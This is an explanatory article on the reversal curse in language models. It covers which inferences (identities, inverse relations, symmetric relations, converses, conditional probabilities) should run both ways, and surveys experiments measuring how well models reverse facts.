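# Which inferences language models should be able to reverse, and which they should not

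## What it means to reverse an inference

An inference draws a conclusion from one or more premises. Some inferences also work in reverse, from the conclusion to the premises. "Paris is the capital of France" implies "The capital of France is Paris", and vice versa. Other inferences work in only one direction. If an animal is a dog, we can infer that it is a mammal, but we can't infer that a mammal is a dog, because it may be a cat. Logicians have studied this difference since Aristotle, and most people get it right in everyday cases without noticing it.

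Large language models have made reversing inferences a practical problem. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) found that a model trained on a fact in the form "A is B" often could not answer a question that gave B and asked for A. Researchers have since looked for training methods that add the missing direction. A method that worked too broadly would do harm, because a model that reversed everything would also infer from "all dogs are mammals" that all mammals are dogs. Deciding which reversals are desirable requires distinguishing between the operations that "reverse" can refer to, of which there are at least five.

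### Five operations under one name

The mildest kind of reversal changes only the order in which a sentence mentions two things, as when "rain wets the street" becomes "the street is wetted by rain". The result is a paraphrase, which *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (Kovatchev, 2022) describes as sameness of meaning between different wordings. Two sentences with the same meaning are either both true or both false. But reordering can change the meaning when a sentence contains words like "every" and "two". "Everyone here speaks two languages" allows each person a different pair, while "two languages are spoken by everyone here" suggests one pair that they all share.

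Stating the inverse relation also replaces the relation word. "Parent of" has the inverse "child of", and "more dangerous than" has "less dangerous than". Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, use the standard definition: the inverse of a relation R, written R⁻¹, holds from x to y exactly when R holds from y to x. Neither statement can therefore be true without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) also treats this link as necessary. Ordinary vocabulary fits the definition only roughly. The strict inverse of "mother of" is "has as mother", but English speakers usually say "child of", which drops the parent's sex. So "Ann is Bob's mother" implies "Bob is Ann's child", but "Bob is Ann's child" implies only that Ann is Bob's parent. Efeoglu and Paschke still count such pairs as inverses.

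Swapping the two things while keeping the relation is much riskier, and whether the swapped sentence follows depends on the relation. A relation is symmetric if, whenever it holds from x to y, it also holds from y to x, as "married to" does. It is asymmetric if holding from x to y rules out holding from y to x, as with "taller than". Many relations are neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "loves" as its example, because if x loves y, y may or may not love x.

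Yuan and Vlachos (2025), in *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, took facts from Wikidata, a public database, swapped the subject and object, and asked whether the new sentence follows from the original or contradicts it. "Nibong LRT Station is part of LRT Singapore" contradicts its swapped version, while a statement that one country borders another entails its swapped version. The test has no relations like "loves", where the swapped sentence neither follows from the original nor contradicts it. Yuan and Vlachos use "antisymmetric" for what logicians call asymmetric. In mathematics, an antisymmetric relation can hold both ways when the two things are identical, as "less than or equal to" does.

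Every relation has an inverse, but only a symmetric relation is its own inverse. Efeoglu and Paschke warn against confusing having an inverse with being symmetric. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used made-up words to separate the two. Given that "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp", which states the inverse relation and is true, and "glon are more dangerous than femp", which swaps the two things without inverting the relation and is false.

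If-then statements can be reversed in another way. The converse of "if A then B" is "if B then A", which does not follow from the original. The contrapositive, "if not B then not A", does follow in classical logic, because it and the original rule out the same single situation, where A is true and B is false. The converse rules out the situation where B is true and A is false, which the original allows. For example, "if something is a dog, it is a mammal" implies that anything that is not a mammal is not a dog, but it does not imply that every mammal is a dog.

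Even specialists can get this wrong. In a list of relations for future study, Berglund and colleagues pair "X implies Y" with "Not X implies not Y", as though a good reasoner should infer one from the other. But "not X implies not Y" is equivalent to the converse, "Y implies X"; the statement that follows from "X implies Y" is "not Y implies not X". The vocabulary adds to the confusion, since many philosophers use "converse" for the inverse of a relation, as the encyclopedia entry does. Using "converse" only for if-then statements avoids much of this.

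Conditional probabilities can be reversed too. The probability of fever given flu is the share of people with flu who have a fever, while the probability of flu given fever is the share of people with a fever who have flu. Both shares have the same numerator, the number of people with both flu and a fever, but different denominators. Suppose 20 people in a town of 1,000 have flu, 16 of them have a fever, and another 64 people have a fever for some other reason. Then the probability of fever given flu is 16 in 20, or 80%, and the probability of flu given fever is 16 in 80, or 20%. Bayes' rule converts one probability into the other, but only if you also know how common flu and fever are.

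### Six statements, reversed five ways

The table applies all five operations to six statements. The operations in the last two columns apply only to if-then statements or probabilities, so a plain fact has to take one of those forms first. For example, "France borders Spain" becomes "if a country is France, it borders Spain".

| Statement | Surface order changed | Inverse relation | Things swapped, relation kept | Converse | Conditional probability swapped |
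|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | The capital of France is Paris: true | France has Paris as its capital: true | France is the capital of Paris: false | If a city is the capital of France, it is Paris: true | Certain in both directions |
| Ann is Bob's mother | Bob's mother is Ann: true | Bob is Ann's child: true | Bob is Ann's mother: false | If someone is Bob's mother, she is Ann: true | Certain in both directions |
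| France borders Spain | Spain is a country that France borders: true | Spain borders France: true | Spain borders France: true | If a country borders Spain, it is France: false | France surely borders Spain; a neighbour of Spain may be Portugal |
| All dogs are mammals | Mammals are what all dogs are: true | Mammals include all dogs: true | All mammals are dogs: false | If it is a mammal, it is a dog: false | A dog is surely a mammal; a mammal is probably not a dog |
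| Most people with flu have a fever | A fever is something most people with flu have: true | People with a fever include most people with flu: true | Most people with a fever have flu: does not follow | If someone has a fever, they probably have flu: does not follow | Fever is likely given flu; flu may be unlikely given fever |
| Rain wets the street | The street gets wet from rain: true | A wet street is one effect of rain: true | A wet street causes rain: false | If the street is wet, it has rained: does not follow | A wet street is likely given rain; the chance of rain given a wet street depends on what else wets it |

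Changing the surface order and stating the inverse relation always preserve truth, because both restate the same fact. Swapping the names and taking the converse can give different results. "France borders Spain" stays true when the names are swapped, because bordering is symmetric, but its converse, that whatever borders Spain is France, is false because Spain has other neighbours. "Paris is the capital of France" becomes false when the names are swapped, but its converse, that whatever is the capital of France is Paris, is true. So a relation's symmetry and the truth of the converse do not imply each other.

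The converse holds for Paris and for Ann because a country normally has one capital and a person has one birth mother, facts that are not part of the if-then form. "If someone is Bob, that person is Ann's child" has the converse "if someone is Ann's child, that person is Bob", which is false if Ann has another child. Berglund and colleagues allowed for this when they tested models on real celebrities and their parents. They asked for any child of the parent and asked each question ten times, in case the model named a sibling of the celebrity they had in mind.

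For "all dogs are mammals", swapping the two terms and taking the converse both give the same false sentence, "all mammals are dogs". English adds to the confusion by using "is" and "are" for both identity and class membership, so "A is B" could mean either. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) caution that "B is A" is not always a valid inversion of "A is B". They use the two phrases as shorthand for a fact and its proper inverse relation, and point out that a test that only swaps A and B may measure "over-reversal".

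Rain makes streets wet, but swapping cause and effect gives a false claim, because a wet street does not cause rain. The converse, that if the street is wet then it has rained, does not follow either, but it may be quite a good guess. In a town without street cleaners, a wet street is strong evidence of rain.

### Recalling a fact and judging what follows from it

The ability to recall a stored fact starting from either of the two things it relates differs from the ability to judge what follows from a given statement. A person who cannot remember who composed an opera may still see that if Verdi composed it, its composer was Verdi. Language models show a similar gap between the two abilities.

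Most language models learn by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each point in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did. The model computes the probability of a text x₁x₂…x_L as the product of the terms p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁), so it predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Training on "Paris is the capital of France" therefore rewards the model for predicting "France" after "Paris", but not for predicting "Paris" given "France". Masked training instead hides some tokens and has the model fill them in from the text on both sides.

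Fine-tuning is additional training after the main round, usually on a much smaller set of texts. It suits experiments on reversal because researchers rarely know everything the main training data contains. By fine-tuning a model on invented facts, such as the directing career of a fictional Daphne Barrington, they can control the order in which each one appears in training.

A model can use a fact it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, or a fact given in the prompt, which is in context. It has to retrieve a fact from its weights before using it, whereas a fact in context is already in the text it is reading.

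Models reverse a fact far more reliably when it is in the prompt than when they learned it in fine-tuning. After Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on facts about invented people, it answered close to 0% of questions in the untrained direction correctly. With the fact in the prompt, nearly every size of the model scored 100%. Newer small models do no better at recall. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5 4B, a reasoning-oriented model, to name the child when given the parent. It named the child correctly 99% of the time, but when given the child, it named the parent only 3% of the time.

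The perfect score in context is weaker evidence of inference than it looks, because when a prompt states the fact and then asks for the name, a model can succeed by copying it. Lampinen and colleagues made the task harder by putting a whole training set of fictional celebrities into the prompt, so that the model had to pick the right person out of many. It still scored almost at ceiling, while plain fine-tuning scored near zero. They also tested a choice between "less dangerous" and "more dangerous", which a model cannot make by copying because both options contain the same two names. Prompting still beat fine-tuning on that test, but by a smaller margin.

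Recall may be less one-sided than these experiments suggest. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without fine-tuning. Direct questions asked for the item that the source text mentioned later, and reverse questions asked for the item it mentioned first. To check that a model had stored a fact, they had it complete the original passage or answer a question placed at the end of it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Letting it reason before answering cut this gap from 9 points to 2. When models had four answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13, and easier for nine.

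Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one. That seems plausible, but multiple-choice results don't settle it, because the options let a model turn a reverse question into four direct ones. If the question is which band played its first gig at a certain club and one option is Oasis, the model can start from Oasis and recall where the band first played. Reasoning before answering might help in the same way, since the model can list candidates and check each one forwards.

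Language models can also misjudge what follows from a sentence when they don't need to recall anything. Contradiction is symmetric, so if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) gave models prompts containing both sentences of contradictory mathematical pairs, in each order, and the verdict changed with the order in about a tenth of cases.

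### What "aligned" means for an inference

In AI research, "aligned" usually describes a system that acts as people intend. Applied to reversal, it means more narrowly that a model draws the conclusions its premises warrant and no others. Given "Ann is Bob's mother", a model is not aligned in this sense if it cannot infer "Bob is Ann's child" or if it infers "Bob is Ann's mother".

By this standard, a model should judge whether an inference can be reversed from the meaning of the relation and the other information in the premises. A model that treated every relation as symmetric and every if-then statement as holding both ways would correctly infer that Spain borders France from "France borders Spain", but it would also conclude that all mammals are dogs and that most fevers are caused by flu. A model that took every statement to exclude its swapped version would read "France borders Spain"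 and wrongly deny that Spain borders France.

A conclusion can also be true without being warranted by the premise, which complicates testing. Every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and the converse is also true. A model makes no mistake if it asserts the converse because it has learned some geometry, but it commits the converse error if it does so because it reverses every "all" statement. The answer is the same in both cases, so a test that marks only the final answer does not detect the error. Invented words like "femp" and "glon" are useful because a model cannot use outside knowledge to decide whether a femp or a glon is more dangerous, so a correct answer has to come from the premise or from luck.

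## Identities and definitions, which should run both ways

Identities are the clearest case of statements that should be reversible. Hesperus is an old name for the evening star and Phosphorus for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. So Hesperus is Phosphorus, and Phosphorus is Hesperus. Philosophers often describe identity as the relation that each thing has to itself and to no other thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) notes that this description is circular, because "no other thing" already relies on the idea of identity. The description still shows that the order of the names cannot matter, because both names stand for one thing.

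### When "is" means "is the same as"

English also uses "is" to say that something has a property, and those statements do not reverse. McGinn, in *The Word "Is"*, gives the standard argument that the word has two meanings. If "the cup is red" stated an identity, the cup would be redness, which is absurd. McGinn suggests composition as a possible further meaning, as in "this statue is bronze". Statements of composition don't reverse either, because plenty of bronze is not this statue.

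The difference is harder to see when both sides are nouns. "Ann is a director" ascribes a property that many people share. "Ann is the director of this film" means, on the usual logical reading, that Ann and nobody else directed it. Because "the" implies this uniqueness, the sentence can be reversed, and anyone who asks who directed the film should get Ann's name.

Formal logic removes the ambiguity of "is" by writing a = b for an identity and F(a) for a property, but someone still has to decide which formula fits an English sentence. Żełaniec (1998), in *Is "Being" Predicated in Only One Sense, After All?*, defends the distinction for sentences of the form "A is B" and argues that Leśniewski's Ontology, a less common logic built on a basic sense of "is", draws it better than standard predicate logic. A language model reads sentences without this notation, so it has to rely on the wording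 and on what it has learned about the things named.

A definition is reversible when its conditions are both necessary and sufficient. "A triangle is a polygon with three sides" is reversible because every triangle meets the condition and everything that meets the condition is a triangle. "A triangle is a polygon" has the same grammar but gives only a necessary condition, since many polygons are not triangles. Everyday definitions often have exceptions that are easy to miss. "A widow is a woman whose husband has died" is reversible only if we leave out women who have remarried.

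If A is B, we can normally replace the name A with the name B in any true sentence and it stays true, but this can fail in reports of what someone believes. Suppose Ann has never heard that Hesperus, the evening star, is also Phosphorus, the morning star. She may believe that Hesperus is bright tonight without believing that Phosphorus is. In *Identity*, Williamson (1998) explains that people can misjudge identities because one thing can appear in many guises. So a model that summarises a witness statement should not change "the man in the grey coat" to "Mr Smith" just because they turned out to be the same man. Reversing an identity is safer than replacing a name, because it keeps both names. If Ann believes that Hesperus is Phosphorus, she presumably also believes that Phosphorus is Hesperus.

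### One right answer or several

A reverse question can have several right answers even when the original fact has only one. Each person has one biological mother, so "biological mother of" is a function: given a person x, it returns exactly one person, m(x). Its inverse starts from a mother b and returns everyone whose mother she is:

m⁻¹(b) = {x : m(x) = b}

This is a set, and it has a single member only if b has a single child. In general, the inverse of a function always gives a single answer only if no two inputs share an output. "Capital of" meets this condition, but "date of birth of" does not, because many people are born on the same date.

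"Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is an identity, so it can be reversed to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother". "Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" requires a different kind of reversal, because it asks for a value of the inverse function. Tom Cruise has three sisters, so there are four right answers, and the original fact gives only one. A model that concluded he was her only child would be reversing the fact incorrectly.

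When a question has several correct answers, scoring can mark a correct one wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reuses celebrity questions from Berglund and colleagues, including "Name a child of Joe Jackson", whose children include Michael and Janet Jackson. Berglund and colleagues allowed ten tries, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the celebrity they had in mind was Michael, a model that answered "Janet" ten times would score zero even though every answer was correct.

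Calderon and colleagues dealt with this by adding details until only one answer remained. The film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but so did other films, so for the reverse question they asked which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered there. They still removed 31.5% of the facts because the direct and reverse questions did not form a valid and non-trivial pair, and another 13.1% after a web search for rival answers.

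### The founding experiments

Berglund and colleagues used invented facts in their main experiment to avoid questions with several correct answers. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of fictional celebrities, with each description meant to fit one person, and paired them at random. They split the pairs into three groups of 30. In the first group, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the second, the description always came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn the general pattern that such facts reverse. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, which made 3,600 training documents.

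After fine-tuning, the largest GPT-3 model answered new questions about these people:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% score is low partly because answers had to match exactly, and a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The exact-match rule does not explain the zeros. Picking one of the 30 names at random would have scored about 3%.

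Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to the correct name after reading the description, since a model can answer wrongly and still give the right answer a slightly raised probability. They compared this with the probability of a random name from the training set, in 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3. No run showed a statistically significant difference, and in 11 of the 12, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. This is stronger evidence than the near-zero accuracy, because it means that training had no measurable effect on recall of the fact in the reverse direction.

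The result did not change when the researchers varied the training settings, switched to Meta's Llama models or enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents. With the larger dataset, a small GPT-3 model named the person correctly 99.9% of the time when the description had come first in training, but still scored zero on both kinds of reversed question.

Another experiment used instructions instead of facts. Some models were trained on instructions of the form "Answer *this question* with *this answer*", and others on "Answer with *this answer* when you see *this question*". Both wordings describe the same behaviour. Llama models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time when the question came first, and less than 7% of the time when the answer came first. Berglund and colleagues attribute the lower figure to chance.

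They also tested GPT-4 on facts it had learned in its ordinary training. They asked it to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it identified 79% of the parents, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for 33% of the pairs.

These two percentages cover different sets of questions, though people often quote them side by side. The 33% refers only to pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its score in the easier direction on those pairs was necessarily 100%. That makes the gap look larger, but choosing pairs by success in one direction also favors that direction. The 33% is also generous, because a pair counted as correct if GPT-4 succeeded at least once in ten tries. Elsewhere the paper gives 28%, which is probably the average over all the tries.

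The celebrity result is also weaker evidence than the invented facts because, as Berglund and colleagues acknowledge, they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. Web pages about Tom Cruise mention his mother far more often than pages about his mother mention him, so the model may have had little training in going from mother to son. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. To check this, the researchers tested Llama models that had no such training, and those were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

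### What multiple-choice options restore

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) used the same invented celebrities but changed the form of the questions. They fine-tuned six small chat models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families, then asked each question in both open and four-option multiple-choice form. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. For open questions, the score is the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response. For multiple choice, it is the share of correct choices, where guessing gives 25%.

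| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name, then description | Description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description, then name | Name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description, then name | Description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

In the second row, models that had learned facts with the name first could almost never produce the name from the description, but they usually picked it out of four options. The bottom row is stranger, because models that had learned facts with the description first could produce the name without help but did little better than guessing when they had to choose it from four options.

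Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' tendency to start from names when recalling facts. They asked the models to write down the most relevant fact they could recall before choosing an option. In the Llama 2 and Vicuna models, between 70% and 100% of the recalled facts had a name as their subject, even when the question gave a description. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but when given four names to choose from, it attached that description to Xavier Pendleton and chose him. The original models showed the same tendency before fine-tuning. On questions about real celebrities, names were the subject of their recalled facts more than 90% of the time.

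This explains all the results in the table. A model that starts from the names in the options can recall the description that goes with each and see which one matches the question, but only if training has taught it to get from names to descriptions. If the description came first in training, the model can't recall it from the name, and the options lead the model to start from the names when starting from the description would have worked.

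Lin and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that models understand that a person and a description are equivalent. This goes further than their results support, because a model can succeed by checking each option forwards, as it can in the multiple-choice tests of Calderon and colleagues. Lin's experiment directly supports this objection. The order of the training sentences mattered a great deal, which it should not have if training had stored a link that worked both ways.

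The habit was hard to train away. Lin and colleagues trained on the description-first facts for 20 passes instead of 3, but the multiple-choice scores stayed near chance. Adding practice questions with answers helped only with the people those questions were about.

### A failure of deduction or of recall

Researchers disagree about what kind of failure the reversal curse is. Berglund and colleagues called it "a basic failure of logical deduction" in an early abstract. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists it under formal reasoning, among problems with logic in natural language. The argument for this view is that identity is symmetric, so "B is A" follows from "A is B". A conventional database of facts can apply that rule automatically. A system that readily gives one statement but treats the other as no likelier than a random claim is inconsistent.

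The case against treating the reversal curse as a failure of deduction is that even GPT-3 reversed a fact almost perfectly when the fact was in the prompt, as the earlier results showed. Deduction needs a premise, and the question "Who composed 'Abyssal Melodies'?" does not supply one. The model would first have to retrieve the fact about Uriah Hawthorne using only the title of his work, and it fails at that step, before it has a premise to reason from. Lin and colleagues therefore describe the curse as a weakness in backward recall, and Calderon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

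People show a milder version of this effect. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and language learners often recognise a foreign word before they can produce it. Berglund and colleagues cite several psychological studies in which people recalled lists less well in reverse. One of these, by Li and Lewandowsky (1995), found that changing the visual layout of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two rely on different processes. The comparison is limited, though, because these are mostly studies of memorised sequences, and Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as a drop from 96.7% to 0.1%. Someone who has just learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally say who the first woman in space was.

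Models may also fail to reverse facts because they do not connect the words for a relation and its inverse, such as "father" and "son". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) points out that most earlier tests do not fully rule this out, and sets up experiments to separate it from the effect of word order. The missing connection may contribute to the failures on parents and children, but it cannot explain the failures on invented celebrities, because "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of" and "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is" use the same relation word.

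"Recall" seems the better label, but it can also mislead, because it suggests a stored link that the model has trouble reaching. The invented celebrities showed no sign of such a link, since the right name was no likelier than a random one. The model had learned to get from A to B but not from B to A. Next-token training explains much of this, as a later section describes. Famous facts are different because a model has probably read many of them in both orders, so it may well have a weak link in the harder direction.

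In the later version of their paper, Berglund and colleagues call the link to deduction a simplification and offer a third description. Writers often vary the order in which they state a fact, so a text that contains "A is B" makes it more likely that "B is A" appears elsewhere. A good learner would notice this pattern across millions of documents and apply it to new facts. GPT-3 did not, even with 30 extra examples of facts stated in both orders. This criticism is about how the model learns, and it holds whether or not the model can deduce or recall anything. It applies only where reversal is legitimate, because writers who state that "the cup is red" do not also write "red is the cup".

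### How current models do

Newer models still answer reverse questions less accurately, but the gap is now modest for well-documented facts. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and found lower recall in the reverse direction for all of them except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reverse questions had become the main obstacle for the larger models. Of the facts these models failed to recall reliably, they missed 40–50% only when asked in reverse.

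Reasoning before answering helps most where recall is weakest. With reasoning, GPT-5 gained 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, so the gap between the two directions nearly closed. The benefit seems to depend on training. Models trained to reason gave correct answers more consistently when they reasoned. Google's small Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, became less consistent, and their gap did not shrink.

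*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons why reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash answer questions that have only one step. The first is extra computation. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The second is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. A short list of facts taken from the reasoning restored most of the benefit even with reasoning switched off. However, when the model invented facts along the way, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. The paper did not test reversal, but related facts could plausibly help there by giving the model another route to a name it cannot reach directly.

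Reversing facts learned in only one order remains much harder, even for reasoning models. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented celebrities again. Lampinen and colleagues had noticed that fine-tuned models always preferred names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the question. To address this possible flaw in earlier tests, Chaudhry and colleagues also trained the model to produce names from the whole set at random, so that every name had some chance of coming up. Plain fine-tuning still failed on reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each.

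They then trained the model to reason about such questions, using a few worked examples and rewards for correct answers, and tested it on 30 people whose names had never been the answer to a description. The model clearly improved, but it did so by guessing and checking. When asked for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it went through the names it could remember, recalling that Cassidy Hammond was an architect, Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, and Maxwell Alderwood wrote mysteries. Each check runs from name to description, the direction the model had learned, so the model can find the answer this way without learning the link from description to name.

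Guessing and checking works only if the model guesses the right name, and the model sometimes misremembers a description while checking it. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, well below the same model's accuracy with all the facts in its prompt. The experiment had only 120 names to search, while a question about a real person could have millions of candidates unless other clues narrow them down.

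Other facts often help a model reverse a statement. In a separate test with made-up categories, Chaudhry and colleagues found that reasoning helped far more with reversals the model could also reach by combining other facts than with those it could not. Lampinen and colleagues had similarly found that, even without reasoning, fine-tuned models did better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may get to "eagles are a type of bird" partly because it has also learned that eagles have wings.

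This probably explains why GPT-5 has almost closed the gap on Wikipedia facts while Gemini 2.5 Flash does poorly on invented celebrities. Wikipedia facts come with many related facts, and other pages often repeat them in a different order, whereas an invented celebrity has only one description. Stronger models released since these tests may have an even smaller gap on famous facts. The harder case in practice is a fact that appears in the training data in only one order and with little related information, such as an entry in a company's internal records used for fine-tuning. For such facts, putting the record in the prompt is still much more reliable than relying on the model to recall it in reverse.

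## Relations that are symmetric, one-way or paired with an inverse

Unlike identities, most facts relate two different things, such as a parent and a child or a country and its neighbour. Such a fact can still be restated using the inverse relation, but the names can be swapped only for some relations. Grammar doesn't show which ones, so a model needs information about the relation itself.

### True, false or left open

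One way to compare relations is to treat each as the set R of all ordered pairs (x, y) for which it holds from x to y. The set R⁻¹ contains the same pairs reversed. The two sets may be identical, overlap partly or have no pairs in common.

| Kind of relation | R and R⁻¹ | Statement | Swapped sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Identical | France borders Spain | Spain borders France: true |
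| Asymmetric (one-way) | Nothing in common | Ann is Bob's parent | Bob is Ann's parent: false |
| Left open | Partial overlap | Ann loves Bob | Bob loves Ann: may be true or false |

Whether a statement can be reversed depends on the meaning of the relation word, not on which pairs happen to exist. If all love in a village happened to be mutual, "loves" (R) and its inverse (R⁻¹) would contain the same pairs, but "Ann loves Bob" still would not imply "Bob loves Ann".

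Left-open relations, such as "trusts", "admires" and "owes money to", are very common. Some relations that look symmetric are also left open. If Alex is Sam's brother, Sam may be Alex's brother or sister. ("Brother" and "sister" are two of the eight family relations that models learned from scratch in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025).) A relation's class can also depend on the sense of the word. "Follows" is left open on a social network, where Ann can follow Bob whether or not he follows her, but it is one-way in the alphabet, where B follows A and A does not follow B.

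For a relation like "loves", which may or may not hold in both directions, the right response to the swapped sentence is that the original doesn't settle it. Tests of inference often label such cases "neutral", as opposed to "entailment" or "contradiction". But Yuan and Vlachos used only the other two labels, and the 72 million entries of the newer dataset in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also come from symmetric and antisymmetric relations. A model could pass a two-label test by treating every relation that isn't symmetric as asymmetric. It would then wrongly conclude from "Ann loves Bob" that Bob does not love Ann, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

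The same assumption can get into training data. In *Ontology-Driven Structural Regularization for Document-Level Relation Extraction*, Menotti, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) cleaned up DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles labeled with the relations between entities (people, places and things). They treated "spouse" and "sibling" as symmetric and every other relation as asymmetric. If an article's labels gave an asymmetric relation in both directions, they counted it as a contradiction and removed both entities from the training data. They found 12,408 such cases among about 1.5 million automatically generated labels. Most may well be errors, since a town and a province can't each be part of the other. But the rule would also delete a correct record that two writers influenced each other.

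### When the sentence decides

The verb alone does not always determine whether a relation is symmetric. "Gab kissed Anna" leaves open whether Anna kissed Gab, but "Anna and Gab kissed" implies that each kissed the other. In *Inferring symmetry in natural language*, Tanchip, Yu and colleagues (2020) studied such differences with 20 verbs they classed as symmetric, such as "marry" and "meet", and 20 they classed as asymmetric, such as "hit" and "chase". They took ten sentences per verb from the web and swapped the people or things in each. Seven people then rated each original sentence and its swapped version on a scale from 1 (same meaning) to 5 (different meanings).

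The ratings did not always match the verb's group. "Applaud" was in the asymmetric group, but "I applauded my best friend and she applauded me too" averaged 1.3 because the sentence already covers both directions. "This imagery will best meet your Web needs" got 4.0, even though "meet" was in the symmetric group, because the verb has another sense there. Tanchip and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict the ratings from 18 features, most of them grammatical. The most useful feature by far was whether "and" joined the two things in the subject, as in "Anna and Gab kissed".

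Whether a swap preserves a sentence's meaning doesn't quite determine whether the inference is valid. Tanchip and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people judged "John met Mark" symmetric but "My sister met Meryl Streep" asymmetric. Yet if my sister met Meryl Streep, then Meryl Streep met my sister. The swap changes who the sentence is about, but not whether it is true. The scale also doesn't separate swaps that must be false from swaps that may or may not be true. "The wolf ate the sheep" and "Ann loves Bob" would probably both score close to 5, although the sheep cannot have eaten the wolf and Bob may well love Ann. With several verbs in the asymmetric group, including "love", "hate", "follow" and "know", the swapped sentence may or may not be true.

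In *Empirical Study of Symmetrical Reasoning in Conversational Chatbots*, Rim and Choi (2024) gave five chatbots the same instructions and sentences. The correlation between each chatbot's ratings and the average human rating ranged from 0.44 for Microsoft's Copilot to 0.80 for Google's Gemini, where 1 would be perfect. Averaging Gemini's ratings over seven runs raised its correlation to 0.85.

Even the chatbots that agreed best with people made basic mistakes. When explaining the task, Gemini gave "Sarah hugs Ben" and "Ben hugs Sarah" as sentences with exactly the same meaning, although Ben may not have hugged Sarah back. HuggingChat, with a correlation of 0.72, offered "John gave Sarah a gift" and "Sarah received a gift from John" as an example of reversed roles. But John is the giver in both sentences, and the second only states the inverse relation.

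### When a prompt redefines the relation

A model may know how a relation normally works and still fail to follow a prompt that defines it differently. *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ConvRe, a set of 1,240 facts covering 17 relations. The facts were written in a simple notation, such as (sword, has part, hilt), which each prompt defined at the start. The usual definition of (x, has part, y) was that x has a part called y, and the reversed definition was that y has a part called x. The model had to translate a question such as (?, has part, hilt) by choosing between "Find an entity that has a part called hilt" and "Find an entity that is a part of hilt".

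Qi and colleagues left out symmetric relations, because both definitions would mean the same thing for them. They describe the remaining 17 as asymmetric, but "influenced by", "consult" and "praise or endorse" can hold in one direction or both. This does not affect the scores, since no question depends on whether a swapped fact is true.

GPT-4 chose correctly 98.7% of the time under the usual definition but only 22.7% under the reversed one, where guessing would give 50%. Even when the prompt reversed the definition of "has part", GPT-4 mostly used the usual meaning. When it had to translate sentences into notation instead, it scored 93.6% under the usual definition and 17.1% under the reversed one.

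Larger models often did worse on reversed definitions, a pattern that researchers call inverse scaling. Google's Flan-T5 models show it clearly when translating sentences into notation:

| Flan-T5 model, from smallest to largest | Usual definition | Reversed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Base | 51.2% | 50.2% |
| Large | 77.3% | 21.2% |
| XL | 90.6% | 17.8% |
| XXL | 97.8% | 4.8% |

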